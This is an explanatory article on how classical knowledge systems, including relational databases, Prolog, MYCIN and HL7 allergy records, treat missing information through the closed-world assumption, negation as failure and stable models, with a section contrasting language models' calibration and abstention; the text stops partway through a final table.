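# How Classical Knowledge Systems Represented the Limits of Their Own Knowledge, and What Language Models Can Take from Them

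## What a knowledge system is and how it can lack an answer

A knowledge base is a store of facts, and often of rules, from which a computer system answers queries. In the 1970s and 1980s programmers built many systems of this kind, including databases of parts and suppliers, programs that reasoned in formal logic, and "expert systems" that gave advice in a narrow field such as the treatment of infections. No store of facts is complete, so all of these systems had to return something when people asked about things nobody had entered. Designers chose different policies for such queries, each based on a view of what it means when a search finds nothing. A similar problem arises with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, although they have no store of facts to search.

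### Facts, rules, queries and proof

Suppose a small clinic keeps three entries and one rule:

```
allergic(Ana, penicillin)
allergic(Ben, latex)
belongs_to(amoxicillin, penicillin)

avoid(x, d)  if  allergic(x, c)  and  belongs_to(d, c)
```

The three entries are facts. Each states that a relation holds between named things. For example, the top line means that Ana is allergic to penicillin. The last line is a rule, which means that a patient must avoid a drug if the patient is allergic to the drug's class. Its letters are variables that can stand for any patient, drug or class of drugs. A query is a question in the same notation, such as "avoid(Ana, amoxicillin)?" Amoxicillin is a common antibiotic in the penicillin family.

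No entry answers that query directly, so the system has to prove it, which it can do by working backward. The query matches the rule's conclusion if x is Ana and d is amoxicillin. The system must then show that Ana is allergic to some class c and that amoxicillin belongs to c. Ana's entry lists an allergy to penicillin, so c is penicillin, and the amoxicillin entry confirms that amoxicillin belongs to that class. Both conditions hold, so the answer is yes. If the query contains a variable, as in "avoid(Ana, d)?", the same search returns the drug.

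Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985) work through proofs of this kind on a family tree in *Logic Programming*. Their program has entries for Art as Bob's father and Bob as Cap's father, along with rules about parents and grandparents. It concludes that Art is Cap's grandparent, though no entry lists a grandparent. The program can also keep the steps of the proof and show them when a user asks why, so the user can trace an answer back to the entries behind it.

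Now take the query "allergic(Ben, penicillin)?" The search finds latex under Ben's name, but nothing about penicillin and no rule that concludes anything about allergies, so it stops without a proof. The method that Genesereth and Ginsberg describe, resolution refutation, assumes the opposite of the claim and looks for a contradiction. Its conclusions are correct if the premises are, and it can derive whatever the premises imply. So if a search has run through every possibility and failed, the claim does not follow from the entries, though it may still be true.

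To answer "no", the system would need a proof that Ben is *not* allergic, and this knowledge base cannot prove that about anybody. Its three facts and its rule would also be true in a world where every relation holds between everything, so that all patients are allergic to all substances and must avoid all drugs. No denial can therefore follow from them. A "no" has to come from an explicit negative entry or from a policy about failed searches.

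### What databases, logic programs and expert systems each add

A relational database stores facts in tables. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) bases these tables on the mathematical notion of a relation. Given n sets, a relation is a set of lists of n values, with the first value from the first set, the second from the second, and so on. Each list is a row in the table. No two rows are the same, and their order doesn't matter. A primary key is a column, or a combination of columns, whose values uniquely identify each row. A foreign key holds values of another table's primary key, so an allergy table can refer to Ben by his patient number and leave his date of birth in the patient table.

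Codd mainly wanted to free users from having to know how the machine arranged the data. In his example, a program written for one of five plausible file layouts would fail on at least three of the others. But tables matter here because they introduce a new kind of gap. A fact such as "allergic(Ben, latex)" is either present or absent, while a row has fixed columns and can exist with one of them empty. For example, a row can record that Ben had an allergic reaction on May 3 but leave the substance blank.

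A logic program adds rules, as in the clinic example. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988) describes the approach as using logic to represent knowledge and deduction to solve problems. Its best-known language, Prolog, grew out of work by Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel in the summer of 1972. The programmer writes down what is true about a subject, and a general inference procedure works out the steps. The programmer can add new facts without rewriting the program. But with rules, a gap in one part of the program can cause a query about another part to fail. If the clinic forgets the line that says amoxicillin is a penicillin, the query about Ana and amoxicillin fails even though her allergy is correctly on file, and the failure looks the same as it would for a harmless drug.

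A rule-based expert system adds the judgment of specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into a knowledge base, mostly if-then rules, and an inference engine that applies them. An engine can run forward, from the data to the conclusions that follow, or backward, from a goal to the data that would establish it. MYCIN mostly ran backward, and when it lacked information it could ask the physician at the keyboard, which an ordinary database query cannot do.

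MYCIN also stored a number with every value to show how strong the evidence was. In *Details of the Consultation System*, for example, Shortliffe lists a patient's allergies with penicillin at 1, meaning definite. Some of MYCIN's rules tested the state of the evidence; one applies only if the identity of the organism "is not known with certainty." MYCIN handled ignorance more carefully than most programs of the time, but when it could not determine whether a rule's conditions held, it ignored the rule. Ignoring a rule of the form "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, rule out penicillin" leaves the drug on the list for a patient whose allergies are unknown, just as for one who tolerates penicillin.

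### "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?"

Mistakes about allergies do happen. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 successive admissions to a community hospital. An expert panel found 112 patients who needed an antimicrobial drug but received irrational treatment. In 2.7% of those cases (about three people), one reason was that the patient was allergic.

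When a doctor asks the question about Ben, the record may give no plain answer for quite different reasons. Designers of health records have had to provide for most of them, and HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, part of a standard for exchanging such records, is a good guide to the distinctions.

Ben may not be allergic. If the clinic writes down only the allergies it finds, it has no record of a negative finding. The HL7 standard lets a clinician enter the negative explicitly, either with a code such as "No known drug allergies" or with an entry for penicillin marked "refuted." "Refuted" is the stronger entry because it means that tests, or giving the drug again, have ruled the reaction out with a high level of clinical certainty. "No known drug allergies" means only that nobody is aware of one, so it can be true of someone who has never taken penicillin.

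A patient's record may also lack allergy information because nobody asked him about allergies. HL7 has a separate code for this, "notasked," and warns against confusing it with a statement that the patient has no known allergies.

Sometimes a value should exist but is missing from the record. HL7 has a list of coded reasons: the source did not know, the source declined to answer, the value may become known later, or the system is withholding it for privacy. The same list puts "not asked" under the general heading "unknown," which is logical, but the remedies differ. If nobody asked Ben, the doctor can ask him. If the entry is masked, the doctor needs permission to see it, and if Ben does not know, the doctor may need a test.

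Ben's mother remembers a rash after some antibiotic when he was four. Under HL7's rules, a clinician can enter an allergy based on weak evidence like this as "unconfirmed." If several substances might have caused a reaction, each gets its own unconfirmed entry so that prescribing software can check against all of them. The clinician changes an entry to "refuted" if that substance is later found not to be the cause. This cautious policy treats a faint suspicion very differently from an empty record.

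A system can also lack an answer because its evidence conflicts. Suppose a hospital letter records a reaction to penicillin, while the family doctor's notes record a full course of amoxicillin without trouble. A doctor who reads both has more information than one who finds no record, and a bare "unknown" would hide it. MYCIN's numbers had this weakness because, as Shortliffe explains, a value of 0 meant either no evidence or equally balanced evidence for and against. For a simple conflict, HL7's rule is that whoever adds a food intolerance to a list containing "no known food allergies" should remove that earlier entry. This works when the new entry plainly overrides the old one, but it doesn't help when two independent sources disagree.

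Finally, the question may lie outside the system's subject. The report of a single hospital visit can leave out allergies because they are irrelevant to the visit. The allergy list also leaves things out, since HL7 assigns reactions to cold, light or pressure to a different list. A search of the allergy list for Ben's reaction to cold will find nothing, even if the clinic keeps the list carefully.

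McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, complained that expert systems usually failed to recognize limits of this sort. His example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline, which would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. When a physician typed in a bacterium that was new to the program, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response." It could therefore detect a word missing from its vocabulary, but it could not detect that a case described in familiar words involved a problem it offered no treatment for, in this example the patient's diarrhea.

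An empty search result does not reveal which of these situations holds, and people who build systems interpret it in opposite ways. In Oracle's *Allergy Intolerance*, the documentation for a health-record interface, an empty reply to an allergy query means "not asked," and "no known allergies" has its own code. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* describes a traveler who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an airline's schedule and concludes that there is none. Both readings are sensible, because an airline can list all its flights, while a clinic cannot count on having all of every patient's allergies on file. The reader has to learn from something other than the empty result which convention applies.

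Designers have taken four main views of what to do:

- Absence means no: any basic fact that the system cannot derive counts as false, a policy that Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption.
- The system should mark the gap, for example with the placeholder that databases call a null, and treat "unknown" as a value alongside true and false.
- The system should give a degree, such as MYCIN's certainty factor, a number for how far the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion.
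- The system should record where its knowledge is complete, so that a failed search means "no" in those areas and "unknown" everywhere else.

### How a language model differs

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and further training favors responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Whatever the model has learned about penicillin is somewhere in the weights, not in a list of facts where an engineer could look up penicillin and find the entry empty.

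All four views start from the fact that a search of a knowledge base can fail and the program can detect the failure. A language model's computation has no such event. It produces probabilities for the next token whether or not the training text covered the question. A model asked about Ben might answer "no" because it learned from some text that he tolerates penicillin, or because "no" is a common reply to questions of that form. Nothing in the design separates "false" from "not learned." The model can also answer "I don't know," but it produces those words with the same weights and the same process as any other answer. Training may still teach a model to tell the two cases apart to some useful degree, but only experiments can show how well it does so.

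Connecting the model to a database does not solve the problem. If a chatbot queries the clinic's records and gets an empty list, it still needs a convention for interpreting that list, either Oracle's or the airline's.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not explain why an answer is uncertain. If a well-calibrated model gave an answer about Ben's allergy with 50% confidence, the doctor would still not know whether to ask him, order a test or sort out two contradictory letters.

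## The view that what is not recorded is false

The simplest policy when a search fails is to answer "no", and programs followed it long before it had a name. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) traces it to the Fortran compilers of the late 1950s. Reiter defined it precisely in a paper written for a 1977 workshop in Toulouse and published in 1978.

Reiter's paper contrasts two ways of reading the same data. Under the open-world assumption, a fact that the system can neither prove nor refute from the database is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, any basic fact that the system can't prove counts as false. A basic fact is a single relation between named things, such as "allergic(Ben, latex)", with no variables and no "not", "and" or "or". In a 1999 review of the paper, the database researcher Tomasz Imielinski called the two readings equally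 reasonable. He also credited Reiter with observing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, follow the closed-world assumption.

### Why store only the positive facts

An airline schedule lists only the flights that exist. Under the open-world assumption, it could justify a "no" only if someone also entered every route the airline does not fly. An airline that flies 300 of the 9,900 possible one-way routes between 100 cities would need 9,600 negative entries.

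"Most of what we know about any world is negative," Reiter writes in *On Reasoning by Default*. He illustrates this with toy blocks on a table, where five entries record what rests on what. A system that must prove every answer also needs eight entries for blocks that do not rest on each other and seven general rules, such as that no object supports itself. Under the closed-world assumption, it can answer the same questions without those fifteen statements. They can still help catch mistakes. If someone enters that an upper block supports the block beneath it, the system needs the rule that two blocks cannot support each other to detect the error.

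The space saved by the closed-world assumption depends on which relation the designer stores. Suchenek and Sunderraman give the example of five pending orders, four of which are late. A list of late orders needs four entries, while a list of punctual orders needs only one, and the system can infer the rest from either list. They recommend storing the rarer kind of fact. The default is then also likely to be right, because it assumes the more common case.

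A clinic could argue the same way, since most patients tolerate most drugs. Answering "no" when the record is empty would usually be right, but the few wrong answers would all be about patients the drug could harm.

### Who does not teach B?

Reiter's main example is a school with four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database stores four of the twelve possible facts about who teaches whom.

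| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | stored | stored | assumed false |
| b | assumed false | stored | assumed false |
| c | assumed false | assumed false | stored |
| d | assumed false | assumed false | assumed false |

The answer to "Who does not teach B?" is nobody under the open-world assumption, because no entry proves that a particular teacher does not teach B. Reiter calls this result counterintuitive. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is {c, d}.

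For the general definition, let DB be the stored facts and rules, and let N be the set of denials that the assumption adds:

```
N = { not P(t) : P(t) is a basic fact that DB does not prove }
```

Here P is any relation and t is any list of named things. In the school example, N has eight members. A closed-world answer to a query is a list of named things for which the query's condition follows from DB and N together. DB alone does not prove "not Teach(c, B)", but N contains it.

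The definition refers to what DB can prove because rules can yield facts that nobody entered. Another of Reiter's examples has three suppliers and seven parts, which makes 21 possible facts about who supplies what. The database stores three of these. Under one rule, whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts, and under another, a company called Foobar supplies every widget. With these rules the system can prove eleven of the 21 facts, so N contains denials of the other ten. If the system had denied every fact missing from the table, it would have denied eight that its own rules prove.

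Writing out N would be impractical for a large database. Reiter shows that if DB and N are consistent, a system can instead find the positive answers by ordinary proof and subtract them from the list of candidates. In the school example, it proves that a and b teach B and removes them from the list of four teachers.

Subtraction only works if the list of teachers is complete and no teacher is listed under two names. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, states two companion assumptions, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist and that different names stand for different individuals. If nobody has entered the school's fifth teacher, {c, d} may leave someone out. If a clinic has registered one patient as both "Ben" and "Benjamin" and recorded his latex allergy under "Ben", a search for Benjamin's allergy finds nothing and the system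 answers "no".

### The assumption of total knowledge

Reiter wrote that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented." If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not use the convention, because an empty cell already means that a does not. Similarly, if a clerk is unsure whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago and leaves the route out, the system will treat the route as nonexistent.

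The clerk cannot fix this by entering the doubt as a fact. "Air Canada flies this route or it does not" is true whether or not the route exists, so it adds nothing to what the system can prove, and the system still treats the route as nonexistent. For every basic fact, either DB proves it or N contains its negation, so the system cannot mark any as unknown.

If the database is incomplete, the closed-world assumption leads to over-closure, meaning a "no" where the evidence supports only "unknown". The open-world assumption is prone to the opposite mistake, under-closure, in which the system returns "unknown" even when a complete database would justify a "no".

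Reiter thought that most applications met his condition. His claim is easiest to defend for records that an organization creates by its own decisions. A scheduled flight exists because the airline put it on the schedule, so the schedule can hardly omit it. The claim is harder to defend for medical records, because Ben may have an allergy that the clinic hasn't written down.

### When the database knows only "one or the other"

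Incomplete knowledge can do more damage than a single wrong answer. Suppose Carla took amoxicillin and ibuprofen on the same day and developed a rash. Her doctor concludes that she is allergic to at least one of them and enters:

```
allergic(Carla, amoxicillin)  or  allergic(Carla, ibuprofen)
```

The system can prove neither that Carla is allergic to amoxicillin nor that she is allergic to ibuprofen, so N contains a denial of each allergy. Together the denials imply that she is allergic to neither drug, which contradicts the entry. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so after one accurate note about Carla the system could "prove" anything about any patient. Reiter's own example is a database whose only entry is "Pa or Pb".

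Rules can cause the same problem. Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas (1984), in *Logic and Databases*, consider a database with the fact that Felix is a cat and the rule that every cat is black or white. The system can't prove that Felix is black or that he is white, so it treats both as false. They also point out that a missing value is equivalent to a long "or" statement. If a row records a reaction but leaves the substance blank, it means that the patient reacted to the first substance on the clinic's list, or the second, and so on.

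Reiter identified a large class of databases in which this cannot happen, the Horn databases. Every statement in a Horn database can be written as a Horn clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative asserts or denies a relation, and at most one of them asserts a relation. The clinic's rule about drugs to avoid is a Horn clause because it amounts to "not allergic(x, c), or not belongs_to(d, c), or avoid(x, d)". Single facts and pure denials are also Horn clauses. The note about Carla is not, because two of its alternatives assert relations.

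Reiter's theorem is that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when the closed-world assumption adds N. Leaving aside the pure denials at first, M is the set of facts obtained by starting with the stored facts and applying the rules until they yield nothing new. In a world where everything in M is true and every other basic fact is false, the stored facts are true. The rules are true as well, because whenever a rule's conditions are in M, its conclusion is too. The system can prove exactly the facts in M, so N contains the denials of exactly the facts outside M, and these are also true in this world. A pure denial could be false there only if M contained the very facts that it rules out, and then DB would have been inconsistent before N was added. DB and N therefore cannot contradict each other.

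Intuitively, as Gallaire and colleagues explain, rules of this kind never derive a positive fact from a negative one. The note about Carla does allow this, because if she is not allergic to amoxicillin, she must be allergic to ibuprofen.

Being Horn guarantees that a database is consistent, but a database can also be consistent without being Horn. If a test confirms Carla's amoxicillin allergy, the system can prove that allergy and denies only an ibuprofen allergy. This removes the contradiction, although nobody has shown that she tolerates ibuprofen.

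Reiter also proves that in a consistent Horn database, pure denials have no effect on closed-world answers. If tests have ruled out Ben's penicillin allergy and a clinician enters that result, the system returns "no", just as it would if nobody had ever asked him about it. A doctor who sees only the answer cannot tell HL7's "refuted" from its "notasked". The denial matters only if someone later tries to enter the allergy, because the system can then use it to flag the conflict.

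### Minker's repair

Jack Minker proposed the best-known repair, the generalized closed-world assumption, in 1982. It relies on models, which are ways of making each basic fact true or false so that every statement in DB comes out true. A model is minimal if changing some of its true facts to false never produces another model. Minker's rule is to assume that a basic fact is false only if it is true in no minimal model, in the form given in *An Extension to GCWA and Query Evaluation for Disjunctive Deductive Databases* (Wang and Zhou, 2001).

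Suppose the note about Carla is the only entry. She is allergic only to amoxicillin in one minimal model and only to ibuprofen in the other. A model with both allergies is not minimal, because removing either allergy still leaves a model. Each allergy is true in one of the two minimal models, so the system treats neither as false, and the contradiction disappears. The system can prove neither that Carla is allergic to amoxicillin nor that she isn't. A latex allergy is true in neither minimal model, so the system still treats it as false.

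Gallaire and colleagues, including Minker, give an equivalent test that uses proofs. The system must not deny a fact P if it can prove "P or C" for some positive statement C that it can't prove alone. If P is the amoxicillin allergy, C is the ibuprofen allergy. For latex, the system can prove "latex or amoxicillin or ibuprofen", but it can already prove "amoxicillin or ibuprofen", so the longer statement gives no reason to suspect a latex allergy.

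A set of facts and rules like the clinic's has only one minimal model, the set M described above, so Minker's rule and Reiter's give the same answers there. With "or" statements, the number of minimal models can grow quickly. Ten patients with notes like Carla's, each about two drugs, produce 1,024. In 1984 Gallaire and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown the method to be efficient enough for practical use with general rules. Six years later Suchenek and Sunderraman saw little hope for exact answers in large databases of this kind, though they reported progress on approximations.

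A stronger rule, due to Suchenek, lets the system assume any statement that does not lead to new positive conclusions, such as "Carla is not allergic to both drugs." Minker's rule denies only single facts, so it leaves open the possibility that she is allergic to both. Minker's rule is safer for Carla, because a rash after taking two drugs is no reason to rule out two allergies.

Still, the repair works only when someone has entered what they don't know as an "or" statement. If nobody has asked Carla about latex, the system still treats her latex allergy as false. Minker and Donald Perlis later developed a method that let users list facts they were unwilling to call true or false, and get "unknown" for those. This is close to recording where a database is complete.

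### New facts can withdraw old answers

If the school now records that c teaches B, the closed-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" shrinks from {c, d} to {d}. In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls monotony. Closed-world reasoning is nonmonotonic because a new fact can remove a denial from N, along with every conclusion that depended on it. Under the open-world assumption, the new entry could not remove any answer.

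This is the right behavior for the query, since the old answer was wrong, but people or programs may have already relied on that answer. Reiter describes a travel-planning program that assumes, for lack of other information, that a client will start from Palo Alto, and plans the whole trip. If the client turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, the program has to undo the first leg and possibly the last, while keeping the rest. Reiter suggested storing each derived fact with the assumptions behind it, so that the program can delete whatever depended on an assumption that fails. A clinic would need similar records for prescriptions. When a letter about Ben's penicillin allergy arrives, the next query will return the correct answer, but Ben will already be taking amoxicillin prescribed on the basis of the old one.

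Nonmonotonic reasoning can also be hard to compute. Before a system assumes that a statement is false, it has to establish that no proof of it exists. Reiter's databases have a finite list of names and no functions to generate more, so a suitable procedure can check every possibility. He notes that no general procedure can do this for richer theories such as arithmetic. Prolog programs can also generate endless new terms. Prolog uses a narrower test, concluding "not P" only when its search for a proof of P finishes without finding one.

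## Negation as failure: answering no when a search fails

In Prolog, negation as failure means concluding "not P" when a search for P ends without success. The idea is older than Prolog. In PLANNER, a language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT around 1970, a programmer could tell the system to search for p and, if the search failed, store "not p", so that later steps treated p as false. *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) reports that the Marseille version of Prolog gained the rule in 1975. The rule had no logical justification then. Facts and rules like the clinic's never imply a denial, so every "no" was a logically invalid inference, although the answers were plainly right in many applications.

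### A search inside a search

The rules in the previous section had only positive conditions. Prolog also allows "not" among a rule's conditions, as in this program for a clinic that treats infections:

```
infected(Ana)
infected(Ben)
allergic(Ana)

avoid(x)        if  allergic(x)
amoxicillin(x)  if  infected(x) and not avoid(x)
other_drug(x)   if  infected(x) and not amoxicillin(x)
```

Here "allergic" means allergic to penicillin, and the last two rules choose a drug. When the system reaches a condition of the form "not P", it sets the current proof aside and starts a separate search for P. If that search succeeds, the condition fails, and if that search fails, the condition succeeds. For Ana the searches nest two deep:

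```
other_drug(Ana)?
   infected(Ana)?             stored
   not amoxicillin(Ana)?      search for amoxicillin(Ana):
      infected(Ana)?          stored
      not avoid(Ana)?         search for avoid(Ana):
         allergic(Ana)?       stored
      avoid(Ana) succeeds, so "not avoid(Ana)" fails
   amoxicillin(Ana) fails, so "not amoxicillin(Ana)" succeeds
yes
```

For the query "amoxicillin(Ben)?", the system finds Ben's infection and then searches for avoid(Ben). The only rule for "avoid" requires allergic(Ben), which has no entry, so the search fails, "not avoid(Ben)" succeeds, and the answer is yes. If nobody has asked Ben about allergies, the program has treated missing information as a reason to prescribe. A doctor who asked the system directly whether Ben is allergic could at least question the "no", but here that "no" is an intermediate step in the proof, and the doctor sees only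 the recommendation.

The system's default assumption depends on how the programmer words the rule. *Deductive Databases and Logic Programming* (Brass, 2017) gives the example of a library that owns two books, one by Ullman and one by Lloyd, and has lent out Ullman's. Under the rule "a book is available if the library owns it and it is not borrowed", Prolog lists Lloyd's book as available. In classical logic, this rule is equivalent to "a book is borrowed if the library owns it and it is not available", because both exclude only an owned book that is neither borrowed nor available. But if the programmer enters the second rule instead, Prolog finds no proof that Lloyd's book is available and concludes that it is borrowed. A cautious clinic could similarly make avoiding a drug the default with the rule "avoid(x) if infected(x) and not tolerates(x)". The system would then conclude from Ben's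 empty record that he should avoid amoxicillin.

Negation as failure also makes exceptions easy to write. *Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994) gives an example in which birds fly unless they are abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws the conclusion if someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Without negation as failure, the programmer would have to establish that each bird is not a penguin, an ostrich and so on before the rule could apply.

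Apt and Bol distinguish this use from the timetable, where the information is complete and "not" only saves writing out the missing connections. In the Tweety example, the information is incomplete, and the program draws a conclusion that it may have to retract. The clinic's rule for amoxicillin is like the Tweety example unless someone has checked that the allergy list is complete.

### Clark's justification

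Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, supplied the missing logic. He proposed that a program means more than its text. A programmer who writes "avoid(x) if allergic(x)", and no other rule for "avoid", presumably means that allergy is the only reason to avoid the drug. Clark's completion makes this explicit by turning "if" into "if and only if". For each relation, it joins all the facts and rules that could establish it with "or" and treats the result as a definition. The completion of the clinic's program is:

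```
infected(x)     if and only if  x = Ana or x = Ben
allergic(x)     if and only if  x = Ana
avoid(x)        if and only if  allergic(x)
amoxicillin(x)  if and only if  infected(x) and not avoid(x)
other_drug(x)   if and only if  infected(x) and not amoxicillin(x)
Ana ≠ Ben
```

In these lines "not" is the ordinary negation of classical logic. The last line, an instance of Reiter's assumption that different names stand for different individuals, states that Ben is not Ana. It follows that he is not allergic by the second line, need not avoid the drug by the third, and gets amoxicillin by the fourth. This proof retraces what Prolog did by searching. A relation with no facts or rules becomes "if and only if false", as Poole, Mackworth and Goebel (1998) explain in *Computational Intelligence*. If the clinic deleted Ana's entry, the completion would therefore state that nobody is allergic.

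Clark showed that negation as failure is sound with respect to the completion, meaning that whenever a search for P fails, "not P" follows from the completion by ordinary logic. The conclusion can therefore be wrong only if the completion is wrong. The clinic's completion, "allergic if and only if Ana", is false if Ben has an allergy that nobody recorded. Denecker and colleagues note that if a theory settles every question of some kind, and the search would find a proof wherever one exists, then a failed search establishes the negation. A clinic with a complete allergy list can therefore rely on Prolog's "no" as fully as on its "yes".

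Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse of soundness for Horn clause programs, which is that search can find every "no" that the completion implies. If the completion of such a program implies "not A" for a basic fact A, then A is in the program's finite failure set, meaning that some search for A ends in failure.

The theorem has two limits. It covers only programs whose rules have no "not" among their conditions, which excludes the clinic's program. It also guarantees only that some order of search fails, which may not be the order Prolog uses. If a program has the rules "a if p and q" and "p if p", with nothing about q, the completion makes q false, so a is false too. A search that tries q first fails at once. But Prolog works through conditions from left to right, so it starts with p, keeps reducing p to p, and never reaches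 q.

The clinic's program is safe for another reason. None of its relations depends on itself, directly or through other rules. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* states that the completion of such an acyclic program is always consistent and gives every basic fact exactly one truth value.

### Searches that never end, and other failures

Programs with cycles are common, though. Drug interactions work in both directions, so a programmer might store each pair once and add a rule for the reverse:

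```
interacts(warfarin, aspirin)
interacts(x, y)  if  interacts(y, x)
```

Given the query "interacts(amoxicillin, ibuprofen)?", Prolog finds no entry and applies the rule, which leads it to check whether ibuprofen interacts with amoxicillin. It finds no entry for that either, and applying the rule again brings back the original query. The search repeats without ever failing, so the user never gets a "yes", a "no" or even an "unknown".

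The completion cannot settle this query either. It implies that amoxicillin interacts with ibuprofen if and only if ibuprofen interacts with amoxicillin, which holds whether both statements are true or both are false. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* uses a program of the same shape to show that the completion can allow facts that nothing in the program supports. Reiter's assumption would make the interaction false, since no proof of it exists.

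A time limit can stop the loop. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Prolog 2.5 seconds per program and recorded any program that ran longer as a loop. But a search that runs out of time has not failed, so a system that answered "no" at the time limit would go beyond what Clark proved.

The rule "p if not p" causes worse trouble. Its completion is "p if and only if not p", which is a contradiction. As with the note about Carla's rash, every statement follows from the contradiction, so the completion is useless even for unrelated queries. Prolog would still give sensible answers to those, as Brass notes, so the completion no longer describes what Prolog does.

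Reasonable rules can combine to produce that rule, even though nobody would write it on purpose. Denecker and colleagues describe a system in which people with access to a file can give others access or block them, and a block counts only if the person who issued it has access. Suppose the file's owner gives access to someone who then blocks himself. If he has access, his block counts, so he does not have access, but if he does not have access, his block does not count, so he does have access.

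The remaining failure gives a wrong answer with no warning. Suppose the programmer of the clinic's system writes the conditions for amoxicillin in the other order:

```
amoxicillin(x)  if  not avoid(x) and infected(x)
```

The query "amoxicillin(x)?" is meant to find who should get the drug. Prolog starts with "not avoid(x)" before x has a value, so it searches for anyone who must avoid the drug. It finds Ana, so the condition fails and Prolog answers that nobody should get amoxicillin. Yet the query "amoxicillin(Ben)?" returns yes. With the conditions in their original order, Prolog would first set x to Ana and fail, then set x to Ben and succeed.

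The order of two conditions joined by "and" doesn't affect the completion, so the answer "nobody" is an error by Clark's standard. Apt and Bol get the same result from a two-line program in which a number is positive if it is not zero. Prolog concludes that no number is positive, but also that any particular number other than zero is positive. This happens because "not avoid(x)" with an open x means "nobody must avoid it", while the programmer meant "this person need not avoid it".

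Clark avoided the problem by allowing the system to test a negated condition only after all its variables have values. If the only conditions left are negated ones whose variables lack values, the system should report an error. Most Prolog systems do not enforce this, according to Brass, so programmers have to put the positive conditions first. Reiter's method for "Who does not teach B?" also avoids the problem because it starts with a list of teachers and removes those who teach B.

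### Two repairs: undefined facts and stable models

One remedy for cycles is to forbid those that involve "not". In a stratified program, every relation has a level, and a rule may apply "not" only to relations on a lower level than the one it defines. The system finishes computing each level before it starts the next, so a relation is complete before any rule negates it. In the clinic's program, "allergic", "infected" and "avoid" can share the bottom level, with "amoxicillin" above them and "other_drug" on top. The rule "p if not p" cannot be stratified, because p would have to be on a lower level than itself.

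The ban also excludes useful programs. In a game where a player who cannot move loses, a position is winning if it has a move to a position that is not winning for the opponent. This rule defines "win" in terms of "not win":

```
move(1, 2)    move(3, 4)    move(4, 3)

win(x)  if  move(x, y) and not win(y)
```

Filling in the moves leaves three rules:

```
win(1)  if  not win(2)
win(3)  if  not win(4)
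win(4)  if  not win(3)
```

Brass counts about fifteen proposals for what "not" should mean in programs like this and names two that survived outside specialist circles: the well-founded semantics and the stable model semantics. A semantics here is a rule for deciding which facts a program makes true.

Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf proposed the well-founded semantics, which builds up the true and false facts step by step. A fact becomes true if all the conditions of some rule for it are already satisfied. A set of facts becomes false if every rule for each member either has a condition that has already failed or needs some member of the set to be true. When these steps yield nothing new, the remaining facts are undefined.

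In the game, position 2 has no moves, so no rule could establish win(2), and it becomes false. That makes win(1) true. Each of win(3) and win(4) can become true only once the other is false, so both stay undefined. This fits the game, since the players can move back and forth between positions 3 and 4 forever. The method also ends the search for drug interactions. Each direction of the amoxicillin–ibuprofen interaction could be true only if the other were, so both become false together.

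Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, took a different route in 1988. They guess a complete set M of true facts and then check whether the program reproduces it:

1. Delete every rule with a condition "not B" where B is in M.
2. In the remaining rules, delete all the "not" conditions.
3. Work out which facts the simplified program yields.

If the result is exactly M, then M is a stable model. One example is the guess {win(1), win(3)}, where we omit the moves because they are true in any case. The rule for win(4) requires "not win(3)", so we delete that rule. The other two rules lose their conditions and become the facts win(1) and win(3), which match the guess. By symmetry, {win(1), win(4)} is also stable. The guess {win(1)} is not stable, because all three rules remain and yield three wins.

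So the program has two stable models. Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to choose between models in such symmetric cases, and they applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one. Later researchers also used programs with none or several. In answer set programming, as Lifschitz describes it, a programmer writes rules whose stable models are the solutions to a search problem, and the computer searches for those models. If a program has several models, a user who asks about win(3) has to specify whether "yes" means true in at least one model or in all of them.

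A program can also have no stable model. This happens if we add three positions in a circle, with moves from 5 to 6, 6 to 7 and 7 to 5. If 5 is winning, then 7 is not, so 6 is, and then 5 cannot be. If 5 is not winning, then 7 is, so 6 is not, and then 5 must be. Both assumptions lead to contradictions, so the whole program has no stable model, and therefore none to confirm that position 1 is winning. The well-founded semantics leaves positions 5, 6 and 7 undefined and still makes win(1) true. Brass suggests thinking of "undefined" as an error marker that stays where the error is.

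The choice of semantics matters most in such a circle. Bao and colleagues use a program with four rules, "a if b", "b if not c", "c if not d" and "d if not b", and ask whether a is true:

| Reading of "not" | Answer |
|---|---|
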